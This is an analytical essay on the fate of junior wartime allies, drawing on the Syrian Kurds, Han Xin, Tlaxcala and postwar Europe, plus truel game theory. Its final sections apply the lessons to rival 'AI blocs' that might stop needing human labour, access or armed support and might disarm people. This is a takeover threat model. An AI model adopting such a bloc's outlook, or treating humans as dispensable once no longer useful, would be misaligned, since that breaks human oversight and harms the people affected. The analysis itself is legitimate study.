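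By December Abdi was an adviser to al-Sharaa. ANHA's *Abdi* (2026) reports that he was still working to get Kurdish rights into the constitution. If al-Sharaa keeps his promises, ordinary Kurds could be better off than under Assad, though with less self-rule than they had in 2025. They have no American troops nearby to help them if he breaks those promises.

### Lost wars and won ones

The Harkis, the Hmong and the Afghan auxiliaries did not belong to a victorious coalition. The American-backed governments in Laos and Afghanistan lost, and France gave up Algeria even though its army had the upper hand there. These cases are good evidence that auxiliaries lose their value when the fighting ends, but weak evidence for Riker's claim that victory turns partners against each other. By leaving their auxiliaries behind, France and the United States mainly avoided the expense and political trouble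 of taking them in, and there were no spoils to gain.

Victory should end the usefulness of local auxiliaries as surely as defeat does, but it should leave them in much less danger because their enemy does not take over the country. We would therefore expect broken promises more often than massacres. About 250,000 Filipinos served under American command in the Second World War, expecting the same benefits as other American veterans. In 1946, after Japan's defeat, Congress passed a law denying most of those benefits to most of them. It approved one-off payments in 2009, when few were still alive.

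In 1886 two of the US Army's Apache scouts, Martine and Kayitah, went into Geronimo's camp and helped persuade him to surrender. The army then sent both scouts to Florida as prisoners, along with the people they had helped defeat, and held the Chiricahua Apaches as prisoners of war until 1913. The government wanted all the Chiricahuas out of Arizona and no longer needed scouts to find them.

These two cases show that great powers sometimes mistreat local helpers after winning, but not how often. Tlaxcala, by contrast, helped Spain conquer the Aztec empire and kept special privileges for centuries. Auxiliaries who went home with their pay and had no further trouble are less likely to appear in history books, so any list of famous cases will make the risk look greater than it was.

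### Who gets out

Evacuation often depended on knowing a foreigner who would help. Harkis reached France because their French officers disobeyed instructions, and a CIA officer at Long Tieng helped arrange the planes for the Hmong. This favours interpreters and senior commanders over ordinary soldiers, who may have run similar risks without getting to know any foreigners.

Visa laws only partly reduce local auxiliaries' dependence on personal favours for rescue. A 2006 American law offered only 50 visas a year to interpreters from Iraq and Afghanistan combined. Congress created a larger programme for Afghans in 2009. Applicants had to prove their service, usually with a letter from a supervisor, and show that it had put them in danger. Many could not trace a supervisor who had left years earlier, or a contractor that had gone out of business. Congress later set a nine-month target for decisions,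 but applications often took years. Congress had also been slow to help the Hmong. Its May 1975 refugee law covered Vietnamese and Cambodians, but it did not add people from Laos until the following year.

Veterans did much to keep the Afghan visa programme going. In a statement published by Human Rights First (2017), a group of them described their campaign as keeping a promise to the local allies they had depended on. Congress had just approved 2,500 more visas. Such campaigns make it harder for a government to break its promise, and they can continue after the war because they do not rely on the auxiliaries' military value. But they need public sympathy. In November 2025, after police arrested an Afghan veteran of a CIA-backed unit for shooting two National Guard members in Washington, the State Department stopped issuing visas to Afghans, including former interpreters.

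Campaigners also argue that abandoning auxiliaries will discourage future allies. This argument is probably more persuasive to a government that expects to fight similar wars again. France in 1962 was giving up most of its empire and had less reason to worry about recruiting auxiliaries again. Visas would have been little help to the Syrian Kurds, because they wanted to govern the place where they lived.

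### Finding the next ally

Stewart (2021) argues in *America's reputation and local actors in a trust vacuum* that abandoning partners makes new ones more expensive to recruit and may drive them towards rival powers. The Syrian Kurds turned to Russia for protection in 2019, but they were working with the Americans again within weeks. The United States had also helped arm an Iraqi Kurdish revolt against Baghdad, then abandoned the Kurds in 1975 when its ally Iran made a deal with Iraq. Iraqi Kurds still fought beside American forces in 2003 and again in 2014.

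In early 2026, about two months after the SDF collapsed, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran and considered using Iranian Kurdish groups on the ground. Syrian Kurds told Reuters (2026) that the Americans would abandon the Iranian Kurds too, and one advised them to demand signed guarantees. An Iranian Kurdish source said the groups' leaders feared betrayal and had already asked Washington for guarantees.

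Iran's Kurdish militant groups still prepared to fight. Responsible Statecraft reports that several groups had formed a coalition before the war and that another joined on 4 March after hesitating. Vatanka's *Why Iran's Militant Kurds Stayed out of the US-Iran War* (2026) describes factions buying SUVs in bulk and recalling members from Europe, Canada and Australia. The United States had given them some money and promised weapons. On 7 March Trump said the Kurds were willing to go in but that he had told them not to. Palladium's *How the Kurdish Offensive in Iran Unraveled* attributes this partly to pressure from Turkey.

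So the recent betrayal seems to have made Kurdish groups demand more for their help, but not refuse it altogether, as the earlier calculation would suggest for people who already have a dangerous enemy. Because Trump called off the operation, we can't tell whether the groups would have gone ahead without the guarantees. The effect on individuals is even harder to measure, because somebody who decides after Kabul that interpreting is too dangerous doesn't apply for the job, and nobody records that decision.

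## Keeping the common enemy alive as a counterweight

Islamic State's surviving fighters helped the Syrian Democratic Forces keep American support after defeating the group. The Kurds had not planned this, but a junior partner can sometimes foresee that it will gain more from a partial victory. A surviving enemy acts as a counterweight because the strong ally still needs help and the junior partner can still threaten to change sides, which gives the strong ally a reason to keep treating its partner well. Strong states can also benefit from a counterweight, as Tsar Alexander hoped to in 1815. Phillips and Wolford found that a strong defeated side helps keep the victors at peace.

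In the earlier example, the junior partner could count on a share of 0.30 during the war but no more than 0.10 after victory. Suppose that a stalemate lets it keep the 0.30, that staying armed uses up 0.10 whoever wins, and that the enemy recovers and wins with probability p, leaving the junior partner with no share. The stalemate is then worth 0.30(1 − p) − 0.10 to the junior partner, which is better than complete victory only if p is below one-third.

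The calculation assumes that the junior partner can decide how completely its side wins. Few can, but the Chinese general Han Xin probably could.

### Han Xin between two kings

After the Qin dynasty collapsed, Xiang Yu and Liu Bang fought for control of China. Han Xin had been a minor guard under Xiang Yu before he joined Liu Bang, who made him supreme commander. By 203 BC he had conquered much of the north and east, including the rich state of Qi, while Xiang Yu and Liu Bang were deadlocked further west. In Sima Qian's biography of Han Xin (available in Chinese and English from the Chinese Text Project), two men urge him to become independent.

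Xiang Yu's envoy, Wu She, told Han Xin that he had survived so far only because Xiang Yu was still alive, and that if Xiang Yu fell, Liu Bang would turn on Han Xin next. Wu She proposed that Han Xin make peace with Xiang Yu and rule a third of the country. Xiang Yu had just lost an army to Han Xin, so he had an obvious interest in giving this advice.

Kuai Tong, a persuader who had already advised Han Xin on his attack on Qi, then made much the same case. He argued that Han Xin could decide the war by joining either king, so he should let both survive and divide the country three ways, like the legs of a tripod. None of the three would then dare to move first. Kuai Tong also warned him that a general whose ability frightens his ruler is in danger.

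Han Xin refused. Liu Bang had given him an army and shared his clothes and food with him, and Han Xin could not bring himself to betray him. He also believed he had achieved so much that Liu Bang would never take Qi away.

Han Xin had reason to be less confident. Liu Bang had repeatedly taken his best troops after a victory, and had once ridden into his camp at dawn, posing as a messenger, and seized his seals of command while Han Xin was still in bed. When Han Xin asked to become acting king of Qi, Liu Bang was under siege and began to curse him. Two advisers trod on Liu Bang's foot and whispered that he was in no position to refuse, so he made Han Xin a full king.

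Late in 203 BC Liu Bang attacked Xiang Yu and lost, because Han Xin and another ally, Peng Yue, had not come to help. He promised them more land, and they came. Soon after their joint victory at Gaixia, Liu Bang took Han Xin's army by surprise and moved him from Qi to a different kingdom. Zhongli Mo, one of Xiang Yu's former generals, was hiding with Han Xin, and killed himself when he saw that his host might give him up. Han Xin brought his head to Liu Bang to appease him, but in 201 BC Liu Bang arrested Han Xin on a charge of rebellion and reduced him to a marquis. In 196 BC Liu Bang's wife, Empress Lü, had Han Xin beheaded for plotting a revolt and had his relatives killed.

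Sima Qian treats the plot of 196 BC as real, but the accuser was the brother of a retainer whom Han Xin had imprisoned and meant to kill. Some caution is also warranted about the speeches, because Sima Qian wrote about a century later and, in his own account, Kuai Tong asks Han Xin to send the attendants away before he speaks.

According to Sima Qian, Han Xin's last words were that he regretted not following Kuai Tong's plan. The plan might well have failed. Several of Han Xin's commanders were old followers of Liu Bang and might have refused to desert him. The people of Qi had little reason to defend Han Xin, who had attacked them after their king had come to terms with Liu Bang's envoy. But Kuai Tong's warning about Liu Bang was sound, since nearly all the kings from outside Liu Bang's family had lost their kingdoms by the time he died in 195 BC.

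### The hare and the hound

Han Xin, when Liu Bang arrested him, quoted the proverb that once the cunning hares are dead, the good hound is boiled. Tradition traces it to Fan Li, a general who helped the king of Yue destroy the neighbouring state of Wu in 473 BC. Fan Li then left the king's service and wrote to urge his colleague Wen Zhong to leave too. *Letter from Generalissimo Fàn to Great Minister Wén* (Jordan 2011) translates the version of the letter in the *Wu-Yue Chunqiu*, a much later collection. In the letter, Fan Li describes the king as a man with whom one can share danger but not peace. Wen Zhong stayed, and the king made him kill himself.

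The *Han Feizi*, a philosophical work of the third century BC, attributes the proverb to a minister of Wu instead. He writes to Wen Zhong while Yue is winning and suggests sparing Wu so that Yue will still have something to worry about. This is a plain statement of the counterweight strategy and, like Wu She's advice, it came from the losing side.

### Liu Bei and Hiero

Four centuries after Han Xin, Liu Bei did build a third state. In AD 208 he had a small army and no secure territory when the northern warlord Cao Cao invaded the south. Liu Bei joined Sun Quan, who held the lower Yangzi, and together they beat Cao Cao at Red Cliffs. Cao Cao retreated north with most of his power intact. Zhou Yu, one of Sun Quan's generals, then proposed to detain Liu Bei in luxury and take over his officers. Sun Quan refused, partly because Cao Cao was still in the north and Sun Quan needed capable allies.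 Liu Bei used the time to conquer what is now Sichuan, and in 221 he founded the state of Shu-Han there.

Shu-Han fought Sun Quan's state of Wu, then allied with it in 223 against Wei, the state of Cao Cao's heirs. Sun Quan suggested to Shu-Han's envoy, Deng Zhi, that the two rulers could share the country in peace once they had beaten Wei. Deng Zhi replied that the war between Shu-Han and Wu would then be just beginning. The alliance lasted forty years, largely because they never beat Wei. For much of that time Shu-Han repeatedly attacked Wei, trying to destroy the state whose survival helped prevent a war with Wu.

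Hiero, the king of Syracuse in Sicily, helped Carthage after Rome defeated it in 241 BC. He had been Rome's ally for most of that war, the first between Rome and Carthage. When Carthage's unpaid mercenaries then rebelled and besieged the city, Hiero sent it supplies. According to ancient writers, he calculated that he needed Carthage to survive to keep both his lands and Rome's friendship. The nineteenth-century historian Mommsen writes in *The History of Rome* that Hiero stayed loyal to Rome when it went to war with Carthage again.

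Hiero's aid carried little risk, because the Romans were helping Carthage too. They let their merchants supply Carthage but not the rebels, and they refused the rebels' offer of Sardinia. Soon afterwards they took Sardinia anyway, which suggests that Hiero was right to worry about what Rome would do to a neighbour that could not resist.

### The Roman debate over Carthage

A century later the Romans argued over whether to destroy Carthage, which they had already beaten twice. Cato the Elder ended his speeches by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and Scipio Nasica ended his by saying that it should be spared. Plutarch explains that Nasica thought the Roman people were becoming arrogant and hoped fear of Carthage would restrain them. Nasica judged Carthage too weak to conquer Rome but too strong for Romans to despise.

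Nasica therefore wanted discipline at home, and he was speaking for the strongest power rather than a weak one. But Diodorus has him add that fear of Carthage also made Rome govern its subjects fairly, and that without this fear the allies would come to hate Rome for its officials' greed. On this account, Rome's junior partners stood to benefit from Carthage's survival, even if they did nothing to bring it about.

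Nasica lost the argument, and Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. Sallust and other Roman writers later blamed Rome's civil wars on the loss of its fear of Carthage. But they knew how things had turned out, and may have changed Nasica's warning to fit. A surviving summary of Livy's history instead has him argue that Rome had no just cause for war. Rome's Italian allies did revolt after it refused them citizenship, but that was in 91 BC, 55 years after Carthage fell, and Rome had faced other dangerous enemies in between.

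### Duels with three shooters

Kuai Tong's prediction that nobody would dare to move first has a close parallel in game theory. In a three-way duel, or truel, the players take turns to fire at an opponent or into the air until only one is left. If no player ever misses, whoever kills one opponent is then killed by the other. Flitney and Abbott note in *Quantum two and three person duels* that with unlimited rounds nobody wants to fire first, so all three survive. But if everyone knows which round is the last, the last player to shoot can kill safely. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that a player who fires into the air gives opponents no reason to shoot back in self-defence.

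This deterrent is weaker when the remaining player often misses. In Flitney and Abbott's example, the weakest player hits a third of the time, the middle one two-thirds of the time and the strongest always, and they fire in that order. The two better shots aim at each other, because each would rather face the weakest in the final duel.

Suppose the weakest player misses on purpose. The middle player kills the strongest with probability 2/3. The weakest then has the first shot in a duel with the middle player and wins it with probability 3/7. If the middle player misses, the strongest kills him, and the weakest has one shot, with a 1/3 chance, before dying. The weakest player's total chance is

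(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63

or about 40 percent. The middle player wins 38 percent of the time and the strongest only 22 percent.

The weakest player would do worse by hitting somebody than by missing. If he kills the strongest, the middle player shoots first in their duel, and the weakest wins only one time in seven. If he kills the middle player, the strongest kills him at once.

The table compares this example with one in which the two weaker players are much worse shots.

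| What the weakest player does first | Chance of winning with hit rates of 33%, 67% and 100% | Chance of winning with hit rates of 20%, 30% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Fires at the strongest | 31.2% | 28.5% |
| Fires at the middle player | 26.5% | 22.1% |

With hit rates of 20 and 30 percent, the weakest player should help against the strongest, because the middle player is unlikely to succeed alone. If the strongest never misses, Flitney and Abbott's formulas imply that missing on purpose is best when

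b > (1 − a)(1 − b)²

where a is the weakest player's hit rate and b is the middle player's. This always holds if b is above about 38 percent. A weak party can therefore afford to stay out only if the other two are a serious danger to each other.

The weakest player can have an advantage even without a guaranteed first shot. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral chose the next shooter at random and gave the three players hit rates of 100, 80 and 50 percent. Each did best to aim at the stronger opponent, and the player with the 50 percent hit rate won most often, 36 percent of the time. In an example from *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024), two players never miss, and the third player's chance of winning falls as his hit rate rises from 50 to 100 percent.

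Adding a fourth player can remove this protection. In another example from *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, the player who shoots first does best by killing the weakest of the other three, which gives him a 66 percent chance of winning. If he killed a stronger opponent instead, a player who never misses would shoot him next.

Real allies also have options that these shooters lack. Polborn and Polborn point out that players in a truel cannot team up, and that whoever fires is extremely exposed afterwards. An attacker who is less exposed has less reason to hold back, so Kuai Tong's tripod would then be less stable than a truel among three good shots.

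### How the strategy fails

The strong ally may notice when a junior partner uses its leverage. By staying away from the battle in 203 BC, Han Xin gained a promise of land but also showed Liu Bang how much depended on him. Unsurprisingly, Liu Bang targeted his army first. Han Xin had no way to protect himself after the war, which a junior partner needs if it uses its leverage during the fighting.

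The surviving enemy may also win. Wei's strength had kept Shu-Han and Wu together for decades, but in 263 Wei conquered Shu-Han before Wu's help could make a difference.

Changing sides can leave a junior partner without protection from either side. Bao, the ruler of a smaller kingdom, deserted Liu Bang for Xiang Yu in 205 BC, and Han Xin captured him within months. Liu Bang spared him and sent him to help defend Xingyang. When Xiang Yu besieged the city, Bao's fellow commanders killed him because they did not trust a king who had already changed sides once. In Syracuse, Hiero's grandson allied with Carthage after Hiero's death, but Carthage could not save the city when the Romans besieged it. The Romans captured and sacked Syracuse in 212 BC.

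The two strong parties can also deal with each other directly, as Antigonus and his enemies did when they left Seleucus out of their peace in 311 BC. In AD 219 Sun Quan reached an understanding with Cao Cao and seized Liu Bei's lands on the middle Yangzi while Liu Bei's army there was attacking Cao Cao. Something similar nearly happened to Han Xin. A few months after he rejected Kuai Tong's advice, Xiang Yu and Liu Bang agreed to divide China along a canal, with Xiang Yu taking everything to the east. Taken literally, that included Han Xin's kingdom of Qi. Liu Bang broke the agreement almost at once and attacked Xiang Yu as he withdrew, so Liu Bang needed Han Xin again.

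## Junior allies who prospered, and what protected them

Hiero of Syracuse and Masinissa both prospered as junior allies of Rome. Hiero helped Carthage survive because he feared what Rome might do without a rival, while Masinissa spent fifty years taking Carthage's land. Tlaxcala, Piedmont-Sardinia and the western European allies of 1945 also came out ahead, though none of them got everything they wanted. The clearest similarity among these allies is that their stronger partners still had a use for them after the victory.

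### Masinissa, Pergamon and Rhodes

Masinissa was a prince of Numidia, the country to the west and south of Carthage. He first fought for Carthage, then changed sides and lost his kingdom to a rival. When the Romans landed in Africa in 204 BC he joined them, and two years later his cavalry helped them beat Hannibal at Zama. The Romans recognised him as king of a much larger Numidia. The peace treaty between Rome and Carthage required Carthage to return any land that had belonged to him or his ancestors, and banned it from fighting a war in Africa without Rome's permission.

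Masinissa kept claiming more land, and the Carthaginians could only appeal to Rome, whose commissioners usually sided with him or let him keep what he had taken. When Carthage finally fought back, in about 150 BC, it lost, and Rome used this breach of the treaty as a reason to attack. Appian says Masinissa resented this, because he had beaten Carthage and the Romans were now taking the prize. He died in 148 BC, aged about 90.

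Two years later the Romans destroyed Carthage and began to govern its territory themselves. Numidia survived for another century. Julius Caesar annexed most of it in 46 BC, after its king had backed the losing side in Rome's civil war.

Pergamon was a small kingdom in western Anatolia. Its king, Eumenes II, helped the Romans defeat the Seleucid king Antiochus III at Magnesia in about 190 BC. The Romans wanted Antiochus out of Anatolia but didn't want to leave an army there, so they needed local states strong enough to keep him out. In 188 BC they gave Eumenes most of the land Antiochus had lost. They gave Lycia and much of Caria, in the south-west, to the island republic of Rhodes, which had also fought on their side.

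In 168 BC the Romans destroyed the kingdom of Macedon, and their allies Rhodes and Eumenes soon suffered. Rhodes had tried to mediate in the war. The Romans took back Lycia and Caria and made the island of Delos a free port, which drew trade away from Rhodes. They also suspected Eumenes of secret dealings with Macedon. Some senators encouraged his brother to ask for part of Eumenes' kingdom, and when Eumenes set out for Rome to defend himself, the Senate announced that it would no longer receive kings.

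The suspicions may have had some basis, but the Romans were free to act on them because they no longer needed help against Macedon. Eumenes at least kept his throne, and his kingdom lasted until 133 BC, when its last king left it to Rome in his will. Pergamon therefore kept its gains for 55 years and Rhodes for about 21, although both had earned them in the same war.

### What Tlaxcala won

The Tlaxcalans were an independent people whose land the Aztec Empire surrounded. They fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then made peace and joined him. In 1520 they sheltered his army after the Aztecs drove it out of their capital, and the next year they helped him capture the city.

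The Tlaxcalans later said that Cortés had promised them the city of Cholula, a share of his conquests and permanent freedom from tribute. *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala* (Guzmán Ortiz, 2021) follows this claim through more than a century of petitions. The first petition to mention the pact dates from 1562, over forty years later, so nobody can be sure what Cortés promised. But he told the emperor in 1524 that he had not assigned Tlaxcala to a Spaniard, as he had other places, so that its people would seem to have more freedom.

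Tlaxcala's most valuable privilege was probably its exemption from the encomienda system, under which the Crown let individual Spaniards take tribute and labour from native communities. Many of Tlaxcala's other privileges were worth less in practice.

| Year | What the Crown granted or recognised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | A permanent place under the Crown, and so no encomienda | The Crown confirmed it repeatedly |
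| 1545 | A council run by Tlaxcalan nobles | It governed the province, but from 1599 viceroys imposed some of its governors |
| 1585 | Freedom from tribute for all Tlaxcalans | Officials went on collecting it as a "recognition" |
| 1590 | No increase in tribute for thirty years | The viceroy added a new tax in 1593 |
| 1681 | Seven privileges in the general law code, including the right to write directly to the king | The council was still asking for freedom from tribute in 1703 |

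Díaz Serrano (2012) concludes in *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* that most of the privileges of 1585 were apparently never respected. Between 1597 and 1608, when the province owed a large tribute debt, the authorities jailed 27 leading Tlaxcalans.

Persistence helped the Tlaxcalans keep some of what they had. They sent several delegations to Spain, one of which attended the ceremony at which the future Philip III became heir to the throne. Ocon argues in *La República de Los Indios* that they preserved their autonomy by appealing to different colonial authorities. The king had reason to listen, since he too had trouble controlling settlers and officials an ocean away. The Tlaxcalans also remained useful. They fought in later conquests as far away as Guatemala, and in 1591 about 400 families went to settle the northern frontier.

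These protections did not save every Tlaxcalan. *Alteridad y alianza* (Díaz Serrano 2008) describes a wave of trials and executions in 1527 that targeted lords who had kept their old religion. Some of those executed had distinguished themselves in the war against the Aztecs only a few years before.

The alliance also did not protect the Tlaxcalans from epidemics. In 1624 the council told the king that only 7,000 Tlaxcalans remained of the 300,000 alive at the conquest. The council wanted lower taxes, and its 7,000 probably included only taxpayers, while the 300,000 was a whole population. An official count finished in 1628 found 12,060 taxpayers. If each represented three or four people, the population had fallen by 84 to 88 percent from 300,000, though that starting figure is uncertain and some of the loss was emigration.

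We can't tell whether Tlaxcala fared better than its neighbours. The best-known estimate, by Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, is that central Mexico's native population fell by about 97 percent within a century. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró (2023), in *Epidemics, Population and Tribute in New Spain in the 16th Century*, examine whether historians can still accept those almost canonical figures.

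*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a blog post, raises the question of whether Tlaxcala gained at other native peoples' expense or whether all of them could have done better by allying early. The experience of nearby Huejotzingo casts doubt on the second possibility. Its people also fought for Cortés, but he put them under an encomienda. In 1560 their council complained to Philip II that officials had sharply raised their tribute, even though Huejotzingo, unlike Tlaxcala, had never fought the Spaniards.

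Tlaxcala's leaders were still defending their status in the eighteenth century. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes documents from 1732 to 1808 on their privileges. Their special status ended with Spanish rule in 1821, three centuries after the fall of the Aztec capital, but Tlaxcala still exists as a state of Mexico.

### Sardinia's seat at the congress

The Kingdom of Sardinia, often called Piedmont-Sardinia, joined the Crimean War in January 1855. Its prime minister, Camillo Cavour, hoped to weaken Austria's hold on northern Italy. But Davis notes that Austria had just obtained a guarantee of its Italian possessions in exchange for joining Britain and France. Sardinia was therefore sending 15,000 men to help powers that had promised to protect its main opponent.

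About 2,000 of the Sardinian soldiers sent to the Crimean War died, nearly all of disease. At the peace congress in Paris in 1856, Cavour sat beside the great powers and secured a discussion of Italy's problems, in which the British foreign secretary criticised misrule there. Cavour had hoped for at least one of the small Italian duchies, but Sardinia received no land.

The larger reward came from France. In 1858 Napoleon III secretly agreed to help Cavour fight Austria in return for territory. France and Sardinia won in 1859, but Napoleon made peace without consulting Cavour. Sardinia got Lombardy, and Austria kept Venetia. In 1860 Sardinia gained most of central and southern Italy and gave Savoy and Nice to France. Its king became king of Italy in 1861.

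It is unclear how much of this Cavour owed to the Crimean expedition. Davis describes Napoleon as a supporter of nationalist causes across Europe, so Napoleon might have backed Cavour anyway. Russia did not come to Austria's aid in 1859, but Sardinia's troops had little to do with that, because Austria had made a lasting enemy of Russia by siding with Britain and France. The expedition made Cavour better known to French and British leaders, but his main advantage was that Napoleon wanted an ally against Austria.

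### Ikenberry's argument about 1945

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winner of a major war can dominate the weaker states, abandon them or build an order that they will accept. To build such an order, the winner agrees to limit how it uses its power, and the weaker states agree to cooperate. Each side then has reason to want institutions that make the bargain hard to reverse.

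A leading state might accept limits because its advantage will probably shrink. In an example with invented numbers, 100 is available in each of two periods, but without rules, coercion and resistance waste 20 of it.

| | Leader now | Weaker states now | Leader later | Weaker states later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 75 | 5 | 42 | 38 |
| With rules | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Under the rules, the leader gives up 15 at the height of its power and gets 18 more later. But it would do better by taking 75 now and proposing the rules afterwards, so the weaker states will cooperate early only if they believe the rules bind the leader.

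Ikenberry thought that democracies are better at making this believable. Allies can follow their debates, lobby their legislatures and expect some warning before a policy changes. Joint institutions increase the penalty for breaking a promise, which is k in the earlier condition. After 1945 these included the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and, from 1949, NATO, with its integrated command and American troops in Europe. The United States also gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952 under the Marshall Plan.

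The rival explanation is that the United States was generous because it needed western Europe against the Soviet Union. The timing supports this. In August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, President Truman ended Lend-Lease, the programme that had supplied Britain during the war. The next year Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, although Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill to continue it after the war. The large-scale aid and the alliance came only after relations with Moscow had broken down. Aid also went to West Germany and Italy, enemies a few years earlier, so future usefulness explains the list of recipients better than gratitude does.

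Ikenberry's supporters can answer that governments agreed on the monetary institutions in 1944, before the Cold War, and that NATO outlived the Soviet Union. Waltz had expected otherwise, and Davis quotes him calling NATO "a disappearing thing". Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane explain its survival by arguing that some alliances also manage other risks, including conflict among their own members. Such institutions are harder to create than to maintain. However, NATO's survival after 1991 was a fairly easy test of whether it could restrain the United States, because Washington seldom wanted much that its allies were determined to refuse.

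### The test of 2025 and 2026

A harder test came in President Trump's second term. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, up from a target of 2 percent for defence alone. In July the European Union accepted American tariffs of 15 percent on most of its exports. On the earlier scale, Europe seems to have kept the partnership on worse terms, though Europeans also had their own reasons to rearm.

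In January 2026 Trump demanded Greenland from Denmark, a founding member of NATO that had lost more than 40 soldiers in Afghanistan. He threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. The European Union considered retaliation and financial markets fell. On 21 January Trump ruled out using force and dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary-general.

These events fit neither explanation well. Russia had been waging a full-scale war in Ukraine since 2022, so if a common threat were enough, the United States should have been treating its allies better than in the quiet 1990s. A defender of that view could reply that Trump saw Russia as mainly Europe's problem and China as the bigger rival, which made Europe less useful. But it is easy to redefine the threat this way after the fact.

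Ikenberry's institutions did not stop Trump from threatening an ally's territory, one of the worst things they were meant to prevent. They may still have made the threat harder to carry out. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, and a December 2025 law restricts large cuts to American forces in Europe. We can't separate the effect of such rules from the effects of the markets, the threatened retaliation or Trump's own calculations. Institutions can probably slow a strong partner down, but they protect its allies much less when its leader is willing to accept the consequences of breaking with them.

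### Five conditions compared

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might protect a junior partner. Some entries are judgment calls.

| | Still useful after victory | Own force or a way out | Rules that bind the strong | Onlookers whose trust matters | Shared aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Yes, as soldiers and settlers | Mainly in the first years | Partly, through royal law | Probably, other native allies | Yes, against the Aztecs |
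| Masinissa | Yes, until Carthage fell | Yes | No | Some, among other kings | Yes, until Rome wanted Carthage |
| Pergamon | Yes, until Macedon fell | An army, but no other patron after 168 BC | No | Some, in the Greek world | Yes, against Antiochus and Macedon |
| Piedmont-Sardinia | Yes, to France | A small army | No | Few | Partly, with France |
| Western Europe | Yes | Partly | Yes, though imperfect | Yes, including allies in Asia | Yes, for most of the period |

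Continuing usefulness is the only condition clearly present in every case. It also helps explain when the gains stopped, since Pergamon's troubles began as soon as Macedon was gone. The other conditions are hard to separate from usefulness. Masinissa's cavalry, for example, made him both useful and dangerous to offend.

Only two of the junior partners had rules to protect them, and neither could enforce those rules alone. The Tlaxcalans needed a king willing to overrule his own officials, and the Europeans rely partly on American courts and Congress. Such rules work best when the stronger partner is divided and someone within it has a reason to uphold them.

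Shared aims seem less reliable as protection, because they often ended with the enemy's defeat. Masinissa and the Romans both wanted to weaken Carthage, but they disagreed about who should have it.

These five cases are included because the junior partner did well, so we can't use them to judge how often any protection works. Many allies who fared badly had some of the same protections. Rhodes had a strong navy and had served Rome well. Italy had a signed treaty and a large army in 1919, and the Syrian Democratic Forces stayed useful for years after their victory. A proper test would start from every junior partner that had a given protection, including those that lost everything, but nobody seems to have made such a list.

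## Which human contributions rival AI blocs would stop needing

Masinissa was useful to Rome until Carthage fell, while Tlaxcala stayed useful to Spain long after the Aztec defeat. How long people stayed useful to an AI bloc would likewise depend on what they gave it. Help in beating a rival is valuable until the rivalry ends, and help with production is valuable until machines can replace it. Any legal rights people hold last as long as somebody can enforce them.

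### What people could offer

| Human contribution | Where its value comes from | After the rivalry ends |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and repair | Production | It keeps its value until machines do the work more cheaply |
| Chip-making and energy | Production, with extra urgency from the rivalry | The urgency goes, but the need lasts until AI systems can run the whole supply chain |
| Legal authority and ownership | Human law | It lasts while somebody can enforce the law against the winner |
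| Physical access to data centres, networks and power stations | Mostly the rivalry | It loses most of its value once the winner controls the sites |
| Information about rivals | The rivalry | It becomes worthless almost at once |
| Armed or political support | The rivalry | The winner no longer needs it, but may fear people who could use it against the winner |

Someone who knows where a rival bloc keeps its spare chips is no longer needed once that rival is defeated, much like a wartime interpreter whose foreign employers go home. People with weapons are different because they can still do harm after the victory. The winner might pay them to stay peaceful, or it might disarm them first, as Liu Bang did with Han Xin.

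One person can contribute in several ways. A technician at a power station supplies labour and can also let one bloc's machines in and keep another's out. After the victory, only the labour is still of much use to the winning bloc.

Rivalry could also speed up the replacement of human workers. A bloc that depends on people has to worry that its rival will bribe or frighten them into stopping work. It therefore has a military reason to build machines that can do their jobs, even if the machines cost more.

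### How much AI depends on people in late 2026

The best figures concern AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Results were uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

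Longer tasks need more supervision. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the following month that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's progress. Both statements can be true, since AI can do a lot of the work without making the whole process much faster.

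*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. We would expect that share to rise if computers were replacing researchers.

None of these figures covers mines, chip factories or power lines. Research is mostly done on computers, so it is probably easier to automate than repairing an electrical transformer. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, most data centres would probably shut down within weeks, however good their software was. But people are helping to automate physical work too. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a glove from Meta that records touch and hand position as a person handles objects. Robots could learn from this data, so people who provide it are helping to make later human work less necessary.

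### Mohseni's condition

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when humans would stay at least as well off as they were before AI. Mutualism, in biology, is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni models AI systems as if they pursued goals, without claiming anything about their inner lives.

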